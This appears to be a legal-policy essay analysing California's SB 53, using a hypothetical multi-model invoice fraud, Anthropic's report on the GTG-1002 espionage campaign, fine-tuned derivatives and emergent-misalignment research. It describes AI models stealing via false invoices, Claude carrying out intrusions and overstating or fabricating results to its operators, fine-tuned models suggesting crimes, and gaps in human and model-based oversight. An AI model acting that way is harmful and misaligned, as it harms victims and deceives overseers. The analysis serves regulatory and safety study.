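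The answer still depends on which alternatives the modeller includes. Halpern takes an example from Wright in which one factory discharges 15 units of effluent, another discharges 13, and 14 units are enough to cause injury. If the first factory could only release all 15 units or none, the second factory's discharge is not a cause. If the first could have released any amount, the second's discharge is a cause, because had the first released only 4 units, the injury would have depended on the second's 13. Halpern regards this dependence on the model as a strength, since it makes people argue about the right model of the facts. A court therefore cannot use the definition to settle a dispute about what would otherwise have happened.

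### Degrees of responsibility

All of these tests give a yes or no answer, apart from the loose idea of a "substantial" factor. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern extend actual causation to give each event a degree of responsibility. A cause has degree 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that event. An event that is not a cause has degree 0. When a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each of the winner's voters has degree 1.

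Suppose a payment tool releases money whenever two of three models approve, and all three approve a fraudulent payment. No model is a but-for cause, because the other two approvals would have been enough. But a single refusal would have made each remaining approval decisive, so k is 1 and each model scores 1/2. These scores add up to 1.5, so they cannot be shares of a fixed total.

This stops the developers from all escaping responsibility by blaming each other. But if only two models had approved, each would have scored 1, so a developer's score falls by half because somebody else's model also failed. The score is also a poor measure of how much a model contributed, since C scores 1 in the original invoice example although it only forwards messages. Halpern himself calls the definition naive. He describes a vote in which one person controls 1,000 votes and another controls one. If the larger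 block can be split, the person with one vote still scores 1/2.

Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as their expected degree of responsibility, averaged over the situations they considered possible. If ten marksmen fire and only one, unknown to all of them, has a live bullet, that marksman has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. One can also calculate blame from what a person should have believed, as with a doctor who ought to have known about a drug's side effects. SB 53 is similar in that a catastrophic risk must be foreseeable, so a developer has to judge its model's contribution in terms of probabilities, before anyone knows what will happen.

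### Dividing an increase in risk

Suppose the invoice system has the following chances of stealing more than $1 billion within a year. The figures are invented, and estimating real ones by rerunning a system is a separate problem. A "weak" model here is one well below the frontier threshold.

| Planning model | Invoicing model | Chance of the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 0.02 |
| A | Weak | 0.10 |
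| Weak | B | 0.22 |
| A | B | 0.62 |

Using both frontier models raises the chance by 0.60. Model A alone adds 0.08 and Model B alone adds 0.20, and the remaining 0.32 appears only when they are used together. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in 2024 that people could misuse combinations of individually safe models.

One way to measure a model's contribution is to swap it for a weak model and see how far the risk falls. Swapping A lowers the risk by 0.40, from 0.62 to 0.22, and swapping B lowers it by 0.52. These differences add up to 0.92, which is more than the whole increase, because both include the 0.32 that depends on combining A and B.

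The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, avoids the double counting. It introduces the models in every possible order and averages what each one adds:

- A adds 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08 if it comes first and 0.62 − 0.22 = 0.40 if it comes after B. The average is 0.24.
- B adds 0.22 − 0.02 = 0.20 if it comes first and 0.62 − 0.10 = 0.52 if it comes after A. The average is 0.36.

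The shares add up to exactly 0.60. In effect, each model gets what it adds alone plus half of the 0.32.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use the Shapley value to divide a group's blame among its members. They require that the individual shares add up to the group's blame, that the shares not depend on the agents' names, and that an agent who contributes more to every possible group in one scenario than in another not receive less blame in the first. An earlier theorem shows that only the Shapley value meets all three conditions. Their measure also includes the cost of avoiding the harm. In one example, a committee fails to pass a bill, and a member's blame score is about 0.073 if changing her vote would have had a cost of 2,000, but about 0.120 if the cost was 500. SB 53's phrase "materially contribute" does not refer to cost, although a court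 deciding a negligence claim would consider it.

The condition that shares add up is open to challenge. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the way the ingredients combine, so that no ingredient has its own portion of it. The 0.32 is much like that flavour, and splitting it equally is a convention, though a reasonable one.

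A more practical problem is that an agent can improve the performance of the whole system and still receive a larger Shapley share of the blame, as Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) prove in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. In the invoice example, suppose Developer 2 retrains B, and the chance of theft with A falls from 0.62 to 0.60, while the chance with a weak planner rises from 0.22 to 0.30. The system that the operator actually runs is now slightly safer, but B's share rises from 0.36 to 0.39. The simple difference from swapping B falls from 0.52 to 0.50, as one would hope, but Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that simple differences assign too much blame in total. They offer a new method that avoids both faults but assigns too little blame.

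Assigning too much in total is a minor fault under SB 53, because A and B can both contribute materially and nobody has to divide responsibility between them. Shares that add up to the whole are more useful when there are damages to split. Friedenberg and Halpern mention work by Ferey and Dehez that applies the Shapley value to tort cases in which the damage from each act depends on earlier ones. Even in tort law, defendants in some cases are jointly and severally liable, so the victim can collect the full amount from any of them and leave them to settle the division. The simple differences of 0.40 and 0.52 seem good enough for deciding whether A or B contributed materially.

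### The choice of baseline

So far the comparison has been with a weak model. Suppose instead that, without B, the operator would have used a rival frontier model from a third company, and that A with this rival gives a 0.60 chance of the theft. The measured difference B makes then falls to 0.02, although B has not changed.

| What takes B's place | Chance of the theft | Difference B makes |
|---|---|---|
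| Nothing, so no invoices go out | 0 | 0.62 |
| A weak model | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| A rival frontier model | 0.60 | 0.02 |

The Shapley value can't settle which row is right, because its calculation also starts from a chosen baseline. The tests of causation can't settle it either, as the example of the two factories shows. For any model with close competitors, whether it contributed materially may depend entirely on the choice of baseline.

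If a court accepted the rival as the baseline, the rival's developer could make the same argument whenever an operator chose its model over B. So could Developer 1, if A had a close competitor. Every frontier developer's contribution would then be close to zero, even though frontier models had raised the chance of a billion-dollar theft from 0.02 to 0.62. Friedenberg and Halpern describe a human version of this problem, in which a hundred fishermen share a lake whose fish will die out if ten of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so each does it too, and each can correctly say that his own restraint would have changed nothing. They propose first assessing the group's blame by how hard it would have been for its members to coordinate, and then dividing that blame among them.

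Removing a component altogether, by contrast, overstates its contribution. If C is removed and not replaced, no invoices go out, so C also makes a difference of 0.62. Any easily replaced part that the system can't run without would look as important as B.

Researchers who diagnose failures in systems built on language models have to choose a baseline too, but they usually want to find the faulty step rather than judge a model. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes methods that delete, replace or neutralise an event in a run and then continue from that point. In *CausalFlow* (2026), a language model proposes several minimal corrections to a step, and the step counts as responsible if at least one of them turns failure into success. This compares the step with one done properly, so B might be responsible for failing to ask for proof of delivery even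 if every rival would have failed to ask too.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses a different comparison, in which the agent makes the same decision again and the run continues from there. This can find the last point at which another try would still have rescued the run, but it would be a bad test of material contribution. If B writes the false invoices every time, trying again changes nothing, so B's measured effect is zero.

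Other work addresses how to divide responsibility once the comparison is fixed. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) combines Shapley values with causal inference, because language models that read a log and name the culprit often mistake symptoms for causes. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also uses the Shapley value, and guarantees that an agent's share doesn't fall when its influence increases. Neither paper specifies what a regulator should put in B's place. *MACIE* (2025), which presents a method for explaining the behaviour of groups of agents, warns that causal attribution is necessary but not sufficient for legal responsibility.

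Estimating a risk is also different from explaining a particular incident. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, study agents that act in sequence on incomplete information, as A and B do. They note that different causal models can fit the same probabilities exactly but imply different things about what would have happened in a particular run. Responsibility also depends on how a cause is defined. In their simulations of a card game, correcting what they saw as flaws in standard definitions changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by up to 50% to 112% in total, depending on the method. Developer 2 could therefore learn a lot about the risk from B from good estimates of the four invoice probabilities, but less about whether this $1.2 billion theft would have happened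 without B.

### Which baseline fits the statute

SB 53 does not name a baseline. The best textual argument for using the rival as the baseline is that the definition of catastrophic risk concerns what a developer's own "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model contributes. One could read that as comparing the world with Developer 2's activity to the world without it, in which the operator buys the rival. This comparison is sensible for some purposes, such as working out how much safety Developer 2 would gain by withholding B on its own, which is 0.02.

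But the act rejects a similar excuse elsewhere. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that a model outputs if the public can get something substantially similar from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer whose model explains how to make a weapon cannot use this exclusion just because a competitor's model gives the same explanation. The exclusion covers only information, but it would be strange to reject the excuse for weapon instructions and accept it for theft.

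The history of SB 1047 supports the same conclusion. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes an early version that covered capabilities for harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". Because the text says "a covered model" rather than "the developer's covered model", the comparison is with a world in which nobody has one. The governor vetoed a later version, and this history does not bind a court reading SB 53, but it is some evidence of how California's legislators thought about the problem.

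The purpose of SB 53 is probably a stronger reason not to use the rival as the baseline. According to its findings, the legislature wanted to alert policymakers to serious risks and harms from the most advanced systems. If the rival were the baseline, a developer would have less to report as more companies gained the same dangerous capability, even though a regulator would most want to hear about it then. Ordinary usage also counts against this baseline, since someone who drives a getaway car contributes to the robbery even if the gang had another driver ready.

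Comparing B with a weak model fits this purpose better. It also narrows the reading under which every participating model engages in the conduct. If a frontier model only translates the invoices into Spanish, and a small model would have translated them equally well, the frontier model's contribution is not material. B's contribution of 0.52 would be material on almost any view. Even a contribution of 0.02 is not obviously trivial when the possible loss is $1.2 billion, because it represents an expected loss of $24 million. SB 53 sets no numerical threshold for materiality.

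It is less clear how weak the substitute should be. SB 53's information exclusion disregards every foundation model, including small ones, so by analogy B should be compared with software that contains no foundation model. SB 1047's version disregarded only covered models and their derivatives, which would allow a comparison with a small model. The two baselines give similar results while small models are bad at fraud, but small models improve. If a model below the threshold eventually gives a 0.60 chance of the theft in B's place, B's contribution will fall to 0.02 on the small-model baseline too, although the system will be no safer. From January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of "frontier model", but its required review does not include the meaning of "materially contribute".

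## Human oversight in a system of several models

The autonomous-conduct prong covers only conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The invoice example meets that condition because no employee reviewed A's plan or read B's invoices. If a more careful operator had put a person somewhere in the process, whether the prong still applied would depend on what that person could see and do.

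### The wording and its history

All three state laws use this phrase, but it is not defined in SB 53, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* or in a late version of SB 315 from the Illinois General Assembly.

Grammatically, "no" applies to every item in the list, as it does on a sign that reads "no food, drink or smoking". Any one meaningful form of human involvement is therefore enough to take the conduct outside the prong.

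Earlier texts used different words, and the changes give some indication of what legislators meant. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) is the text of the vetoed 2024 bill. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes New York's original version. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on July 16, 2025, summarises the bill as it stood that month.

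| Text | Condition on human involvement | Cyberattacks that people closely direct |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Covered, if on critical infrastructure |
| Original RAISE Act (2025) | "no meaningful human intervention" | Not covered |
| SB 53 in July 2025 | "limited human intervention" | Covered |
| SB 53 as enacted | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Not covered |

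Under SB 1047, B's conduct might have stayed within the definition even if an operator read a summary of the accounts once a week, because "limited" oversight can still be real oversight. "No meaningful" oversight is a harder condition to satisfy, and the change was probably deliberate. The committee's September analysis, which has the same title as the July one, lists narrower definitions among the amendments that responded to the bill's opponents, though it doesn't mention this phrase.

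New York also narrowed its condition. Originally, only intervention could take a model's conduct outside the definition, so a person who watched without interfering might not have counted. Oversight and supervision now count as well. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) treats the amended definition as covering the same general categories of conduct in revised language, but the revision could change the result in a close case.

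The September analysis does not explain "meaningful". Its closest comment is that frontier models can commit crimes in new ways because they can operate "with minimal or no human prompting". But prompting is different from oversight, since a person can start a system with one sentence and then watch every step, or write ten pages of instructions and then leave the system unmonitored.

SB 1047 had a separate category of incident for a model that autonomously behaved "other than at the request of a user". SB 53's prong has no such requirement, so a model that does exactly what its user asked can still satisfy the prong if nobody oversees the conduct.

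### What would make oversight meaningful

SB 53 does not specify whose employee the human overseer must be. The operator's staff are the obvious candidates. Developer 2's safety staff might also qualify if they were watching B's traffic and could cut off access. The act refers elsewhere to a model evading the control of its "frontier developer or user", which suggests that legislators had both in mind. The customers who received the invoices are poor candidates because they could refuse to pay but had no authority over B.

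The oversight also has to cover the relevant conduct, because the statute applies the phrase to the conduct rather than to the model or the system. If that conduct is B sending invoices, a manager's close attention to A's planning matters only if it also covered what B would send.

How early a person must look depends on how quickly the harm becomes irreversible. The invoice theft took months, so an employee who audited the week's invoices every Friday could have prevented most of the loss. A weekly audit would come too late to stop a cyberattack that finished in an hour.

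The remaining factors are information and power. A workable test is whether someone actually reviewed the conduct, had a reasonable chance of noticing what made it harmful, and could have stopped it in time. The test requires a review but not a successful one, because if it required success, every undetected disaster would count as autonomous in hindsight. If a supervisor had the delivery records and a stop button but never logged in, the conduct had no oversight in the ordinary sense.

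### Four ways of involving a person

Suppose a manager approves A's plan but never sees B's invoices. If the plan shows that the goods never shipped, the manager has knowingly approved a fraud. That is meaningful oversight of A, and arguably of B too, as long as B only carries out what the manager approved. If B doubled the amounts on its own, nobody oversaw the doubling. In the original example, though, nothing in A's list suggests that the orders are fictitious, so a manager without access to the delivery records would not have learned of the fraud even by reading every line.

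A different operator might hide the plan from everyone but require a clerk to approve each invoice. The clerk can stop the whole theft by rejecting each invoice, but is in much the same position as B, because each one looks genuine. The review is meaningful only if the clerk could check something else. If the clerk had easy access to the delivery records, there was oversight and the clerk did it badly. If only A could read them, the clerk's approval shows little more than that the invoice was correctly formatted.

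Speed can make an approval meaningless even when the reviewer has every relevant record. At 300 invoices an hour, a clerk has 12 seconds for each. Checking a random sample may be better. A 5% sample would be 15 invoices an hour, with four minutes for each. Suppose 2% of invoices are false and the clerk recognises any false one in the sample. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.98^15, or about 26%, in the first hour, and about 95% after ten hours. If a scheme lasts for months, sampling could therefore provide much more oversight than having the clerk approve every invoice.

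An operator could also have another model, M, review B's work and block anything suspicious. M might do this much better than a tired clerk, but the statute specifies human oversight, so M's approval alone leaves B's conduct within the prong. Oddly, a system monitored well by a model can therefore count as autonomous while one monitored badly by a person does not. A person can still be involved through M, for example by deciding on the invoices that M flags. For the invoices that M passes, the person has overseen only M. It is unclear whether that counts as supervising B, though the argument is stronger if someone regularly tests M with known false invoices than if someone switched M on and never checked it.

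### Differences between models in one run

Operators tend to add human approval at particular points in the software, so one run can contain both supervised and unsupervised models. If the scaffold holds every plan for a manager but sends emails automatically, a person sees A's plans but nobody sees B's emails before they go out. If the engineers move the approval step to the email tool, a person sees B's emails instead of A's plans, although neither model has changed. A model's autonomy in this sense depends on its place in the scaffold. Developer 2 can test what B does without supervision, but it cannot learn from those tests how often operators will leave B unsupervised.

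The model that commits the crime may not be the one that acts without oversight. Suppose the manager knowingly approves A's plan to bill for undelivered goods. If only a model that knows of the fraud can commit theft, A committed it, but under human oversight. Even if B's sending of the invoices counts as unsupervised, B did not commit theft because it believed they were true. No single model both committed theft and acted without oversight, so the theft falls outside the prong. That outcome is tolerable because prosecutors can pursue the manager for the theft.

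Supervision of the same model can also vary from hour to hour. If the clerk works office hours and the system runs all night, nobody oversees the invoices that B sends at 3 a.m. unless someone reviews them in the morning. SB 53 requires the incident to involve unsupervised conduct of a listed kind, but its text suggests that this conduct need not account for the full $1 billion loss.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

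In an espionage campaign against roughly 30 organisations in 2025, people approved some steps and Anthropic's model, Claude, carried out many others alone. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The group's scaffold ran several instances of Claude, which divided the operation into tasks and carried them out.

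Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work independently and that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. The company inferred this from the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. Its full report does not give the number of human decisions, but it describes where they occurred. People chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to active exploitation, authorised the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and made the final decisions about which data to take and keep.

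Two examples in the report include times. In one, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the exploitation. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting data from a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take. By these figures, the person accounted for about 1 to 14 percent of the combined time.

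SB 53 was not yet in effect, and Anthropic does not estimate the damage in dollars. The campaign is still a useful case for examining whether conduct like this had "no meaningful" human oversight.

#### The case for calling it autonomous

Choosing a target is a kind of request, and the prong has no exception for conduct that a user requested. Between human decisions, Claude worked for hours without review. At its peak, the system carried out several operations per second, so no one could have approved each one.

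The approvals were also less informed than they appear, because people were reviewing findings written by Claude, which Anthropic reports frequently overstated its results and occasionally fabricated data. In the database example, Claude had already created an account for continued access and copied the query results to a local system before anyone reviewed them. Refusing approval at that point could have limited what the group kept, but it could not have prevented the intrusion.

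SB 53's purpose is also a reason not to count the attackers' supervision of Claude as human oversight. The statute's findings list AI-enabled hacking and malicious use among the risks that concerned the legislature, and the attackers' supervision protected nobody from those risks. If such supervision takes an attack outside the prong, a criminal group can keep its attacks outside it just by managing them well.

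#### The case against

People made a decision each time the operation became more serious, and they could have said no. A judge who signs a search warrant does almost none of the searching, but the approval is meaningful because the search can't lawfully go ahead without it. The 80 to 90 percent figure is Claude's share of the work, which is a poor measure of who controlled the operation. The prong applies only if there was no meaningful supervision, and Anthropic itself describes people as having "strategic supervisory roles".

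Claude's errors also support this side. According to Anthropic, they meant the attackers had to validate all claimed results carefully, which implies a fair amount of human checking. The legislative history supports it too. In July 2025 the bill covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" whatever the human role, which would easily have included GTG-1002. The legislature then made the absence of oversight a condition. The enacted phrase refers to human oversight without requiring that the human be well-intentioned.

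For the campaign as a whole, the case against autonomy seems stronger than the case for it. It is weaker for the stretches between human approvals. If a court treated a few hours of data extraction as separate conduct, the earlier permission to use the credentials might be too general to count as meaningful oversight of everything that followed. An attack on an organisation that no person had chosen would be the clearest case for autonomy, but Anthropic does not report one.

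Anthropic's evidence is also stronger on what Claude did than on what people failed to do. The company could see only the use of Claude, so it would not have seen operators watching the scaffold's progress on their own screens. The request rate rules out individual approval of every step, but someone could still have been watching and able to stop the run. Anthropic wrote before any reporting duty applied, whereas a developer deciding whether it must file a report would have a reason to emphasise the human approvals.

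### Tests that reach a real organisation

A model can attack a real company without anyone intending harm. Suppose Developer 2 lends B to an outside evaluator, which tells B to break into a fictional company on a practice network that is meant to be closed. Someone has mistakenly left the network connected to the internet, and B breaks into a real firm.

The evaluator controls the network and the instructions, and can usually stop the run. Developer 2 controls the weights and, if it hosts B, can cut off access. B's outputs determine each step, including which of the reachable machines to attack. The evaluator's staff may be watching closely, but if they see the target described as fictional on their screens, they can stop B but lack the information that would lead them to do so. Their oversight is meaningful only if reasonable care would have revealed the mistake, perhaps because an address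 outside the practice network appeared in the log.

In GTG-1002, humans chose the targets, which counts against calling the conduct autonomous. That argument is much weaker here, because the evaluator chose a fictional company and permitted an attack on it, but nobody chose the real one.

SB 53 has no general exemption for tests, so Developer 2 could not avoid the prong merely because B was being tested. The law's definition of "deploy" excludes giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so giving the evaluator access to B is not deployment. But catastrophic risk can also come from a developer's development or use of a model, and testing is plausibly part of development. The list of critical safety incidents exempts certain evaluations, but only where a model deceives its developer.

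### Records of oversight

An investigator will usually have to work out what human oversight took place from records the operator kept for other reasons. Four kinds of record are especially relevant, but each is incomplete.

| Record | What it can support | What it fails to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Approval times | Someone responded before the act, after a certain delay | That a person rather than a script responded, or that the person read anything |
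| What the approver saw | Which facts the approver could have noticed | That the approver understood them, or that the model's account was true |
| Rejected requests | The approver could refuse and sometimes did | That anyone examined the request that caused the harm |
| An unused stop control | The operator had planned for a way to intervene | That anyone was watching, or that the control would have worked in time |

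Approval times are more useful for disproving oversight than for proving it. If a clerk's account approved 300 invoices in a minute, nobody read them. But if each approval took four minutes, the clerk may have been reading carefully or doing something else. The times are more informative if the investigator also has a copy of the screen and can estimate how long a careful reader would have needed.

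An investigator needs a record of the screen as the approver saw it at the time. Reconstructing it from the full trace would be misleading, because the trace includes A's access to the delivery records and the clerk's screen may not have. If a model wrote the summary, as in GTG-1002, the investigator also needs the underlying results to find out whether the approver was reviewing what happened or only the model's version of it.

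If the clerk rejected nothing, they may have approved everything without looking, or they may have seen nothing wrong. Rejections can mislead too, so the reasons for them matter more than the number. A clerk who returned forty invoices for spelling mistakes was clearly reading them, but not checking for fraud.

An unused stop control is the weakest of the four, because it would go unused whether an attentive supervisor saw no problem or nobody was watching. An operator may still cite it as evidence of supervision, and a developer that wants to avoid filing a report has an interest in agreeing. Login records and earlier drills would help to show whether anyone was watching. The operator could get better evidence by occasionally inserting a false invoice and recording whether the clerk caught it, which would directly test whether the review could detect this kind of fraud.

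Missing records do not prove that there was no human oversight, because a manager might have approved a plan by telephone. Missing records are a bigger problem for the autonomous-conduct prong than for most legal tests, because whoever relies on it has to prove that something did not happen.

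## Fine-tuned and open-weight models run by third parties

So far, the operator in the invoice example has run Models A and B exactly as their developers released them. Suppose instead that B is an open-weight model, which Developer 2 trained with 2×10^26 operations. A small software firm downloads B and fine-tunes it on thousands of debt-collection letters, some of them deceptive. Developer 2 does not know that this derivative, B2, exists. The operator installs B2 on its own servers and gives it access to the delivery records. B2 then starts billing customers for goods that never shipped, although A gave it no plan to do so.

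### What connects a derivative to its original developer

When a company runs its own model, that company made the weights, gave the model its abilities and tendencies, and can switch it off. With B2, different parties did these things:

- B2's weights descend from B's. The firm adjusted them but did not start afresh.
- The dangerous capability comes mainly from Developer 2, because B could already read accounts, write convincing invoices and use an email tool.
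- The disposition to commit fraud appeared only after the firm's fine-tuning, although something in B may have made it easy to bring out.
- The operator had control at the time of the theft. Developer 2 could neither see B2 nor stop it.

Whether B2 is still Developer 2's model therefore depends on why someone is asking. Capability matters a great deal to material contribution, because the firm would probably have produced a model much less effective at fraud if it had started from a weak one. Control matters more to a negligence claim about how someone ran B2. The duty to report incidents involving a developer's own frontier models could depend only on whether B2 descends from one of them.

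Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Much of the student's capability may come from the teacher, even if the student's weights are not derived from the teacher's.

### How SB 53 counts fine-tuning

SB 53 has no separate category for derivatives, but it counts the computing power used for fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". B2 is therefore very probably a frontier model, since a little more training would be an odd reason for B to lose that status.

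It is harder to say whether the small firm is now a frontier developer. According to Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, the statute seems to require a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model to count the computing power used to train the base model. His example is Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer, and it might not be able to find out, because Alibaba has not disclosed how much computing power it used. But Curl also sees a risk that, if the base model is ignored, companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, could deploy models near the frontier with little oversight.

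The definition of a frontier developer has another condition that favours the small firm. It covers a person who trained a frontier model "with respect to which the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold. The firm itself used a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations. If Developer 2's training run counted as the firm's own use, the words "the person has used" would be redundant for a finished model. The opposing argument is that the condition refers back to the specifications for a frontier model, which include the original run. The narrower reading, which counts only the firm's own computing, seems better and also fits the legislature's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

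Law firms have been cautious about New York's identical wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, but its list does not mention fine-tuning. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

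Even on the broad reading, a small firm would be too small to face the civil penalties, though it would have to publish a basic transparency report when it deployed B2 and report critical safety incidents. Airbnb, with revenue above $500 million, could face the penalties.

Under the narrow reading, some frontier models have no frontier developer. Suppose one company trains a base model with 9×10^25 operations and another fine-tunes it with 2×10^25. The total is 1.1×10^26, which makes the result a frontier model, but neither company has used 10^26 operations. This isn't a problem for B2, because Developer 2 crossed the threshold on its own. Even if B2 is not one of Developer 2's frontier models, the theft may still "pertain to" B, which the firm used to make B2.

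Curl proposes counting all the computing power that went into a model while limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. He suggests that California's Department of Technology adopt this approach, but the department can only recommend changes to the legislature. Public input for the department's first review closed on June 1, 2026, according to its page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The department must consider how easily a person can tell in advance whether the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Both considerations count against a rule that depends on a base model's undisclosed computing power.

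### SB 1047 and the European guidelines

Under SB 1047, as reproduced in AGORA, a fine-tuned version of a covered model became a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, and whoever did the fine-tuning became its developer. Otherwise, the fine-tuned version was generally a "covered model derivative", and the original developer's safety protocol had to describe how its tests dealt with the possibility that someone could use a derivative to cause critical harm. Before release, the original developer also had to take reasonable care that the actions of its model and of the derivatives could be "accurately and reliably attributed to them", a duty that SB 53 does not impose.

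This summary simplifies the bill's wording. Read literally, the clause on smaller fine-tunes covered only those that used no more than 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, so a cheap fine-tune would fit neither category. That was probably a mistake, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* simply describes 3×10^25 as the threshold at which a fine-tune becomes non-derivative. The bill also counted any copy "combined with other software" as a derivative, so most cheap fine-tunes would qualify once an operator put them in a scaffold.

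In the European Union, the AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than one third of the computing power that went into the original model, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The test does not apply to the original provider, whose own later training never creates a new model, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

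When a modifier becomes a provider, the original provider may still have to comply too, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The modifier has to document only the data and computing power it added. But if the original model is one with systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

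### One base model and three descendants

Suppose three companies build on B. One fine-tunes it with 5×10^25 operations, a quarter of the number used to train B. Another fine-tunes it with 4×10^24, or 2 percent. The third trains a student model from scratch on B's outputs, with 6×10^25 operations. For the table, we assume that only the 5×10^25 fine-tune costs more than $10 million.

| New model | SB 53 and the final RAISE Act | SB 1047 | EU guidelines |
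|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune, 5×10^25 | Frontier model, but the modifier is probably not a frontier developer | New covered model, with the modifier as developer | Modifier is not a provider on the one-third test |
| Fine-tune, 4×10^24 | Same as above | Probably a derivative of B | Modifier is not a provider on the one-third test |
| Student, 6×10^25 | Not a frontier model | Not covered | Probably a separate model, so the one-third test does not apply |

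The 5×10^25 fine-tune exceeds SB 1047's fixed threshold of 3×10^25 but falls below the European threshold, which is a third of the base model's 2×10^26, or about 6.7×10^25. The European threshold rises with the base model's training compute, so a modifier must use more compute to take over responsibility for a larger model, while SB 1047's threshold stays the same whatever the base model's size.

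Under the European rules, the same company could instead become a provider just because Developer 2 did not disclose how much computing power it used to train B. A modifier that neither knows nor can estimate that figure must use a fallback threshold, which Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* gives as a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3×10^24, for a model with systemic risk. If B has systemic risk, as a model of this size presumably would, even the 4×10^24 fine-tune would exceed that threshold.

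The distilled student would have had the best chance of being covered under New York's original RAISE Act. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), that version also counted a model as a frontier model if it was made from one by "knowledge distillation" and the computing cost more than $5 million. It defined the technique as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. The March 2026 amendment removed this provision and a separate cost threshold for frontier models.

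If the student carried out the invoice theft alone, the theft would fall outside SB 53's autonomous-conduct prong, however much B had contributed to the student's abilities. Curl warns that a developer could exploit this by training a large teacher and releasing a smaller student with frontier capabilities. He suggests that the student's total may need to include the teacher's computing power, though this would blur the line between the two models and be hard to trace. It would also require amending the statute. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the exclusion of foundation models below the compute threshold among the changes that addressed objections from SB 53's opponents, so the legislature almost certainly excluded them deliberately.

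### How narrow fine-tuning changes broad conduct

The computing power used to modify a model is at best a rough guide to how much capability the modification adds, and a much worse guide to how it changes the model's disposition. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. They found that this narrow training could make the model behave maliciously in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

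*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to eight kinds of advice, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject, a model generated 6,000 questions with correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong answers. The researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set and tested them with 44 prompts, counting an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards humans or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Models trained on wrong answers in any of the subjects became substantially misaligned, while those trained on correct answers did not. Asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

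Training like this falls far below every threshold in the table. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text. Training a hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each would take about 3.6×10^18 operations, roughly a millionth of the 4×10^24 fine-tune.

The comparison with correct answers suggests that the modifier's data caused the bad conduct. However, several of Wang and colleagues' other results suggest that the original model supplied part of the disposition:

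- They compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, and found a feature associated with toxic characters in text. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o made it give misaligned answers without any fine-tuning. Weakening it in the misaligned versions suppressed their misalignment.
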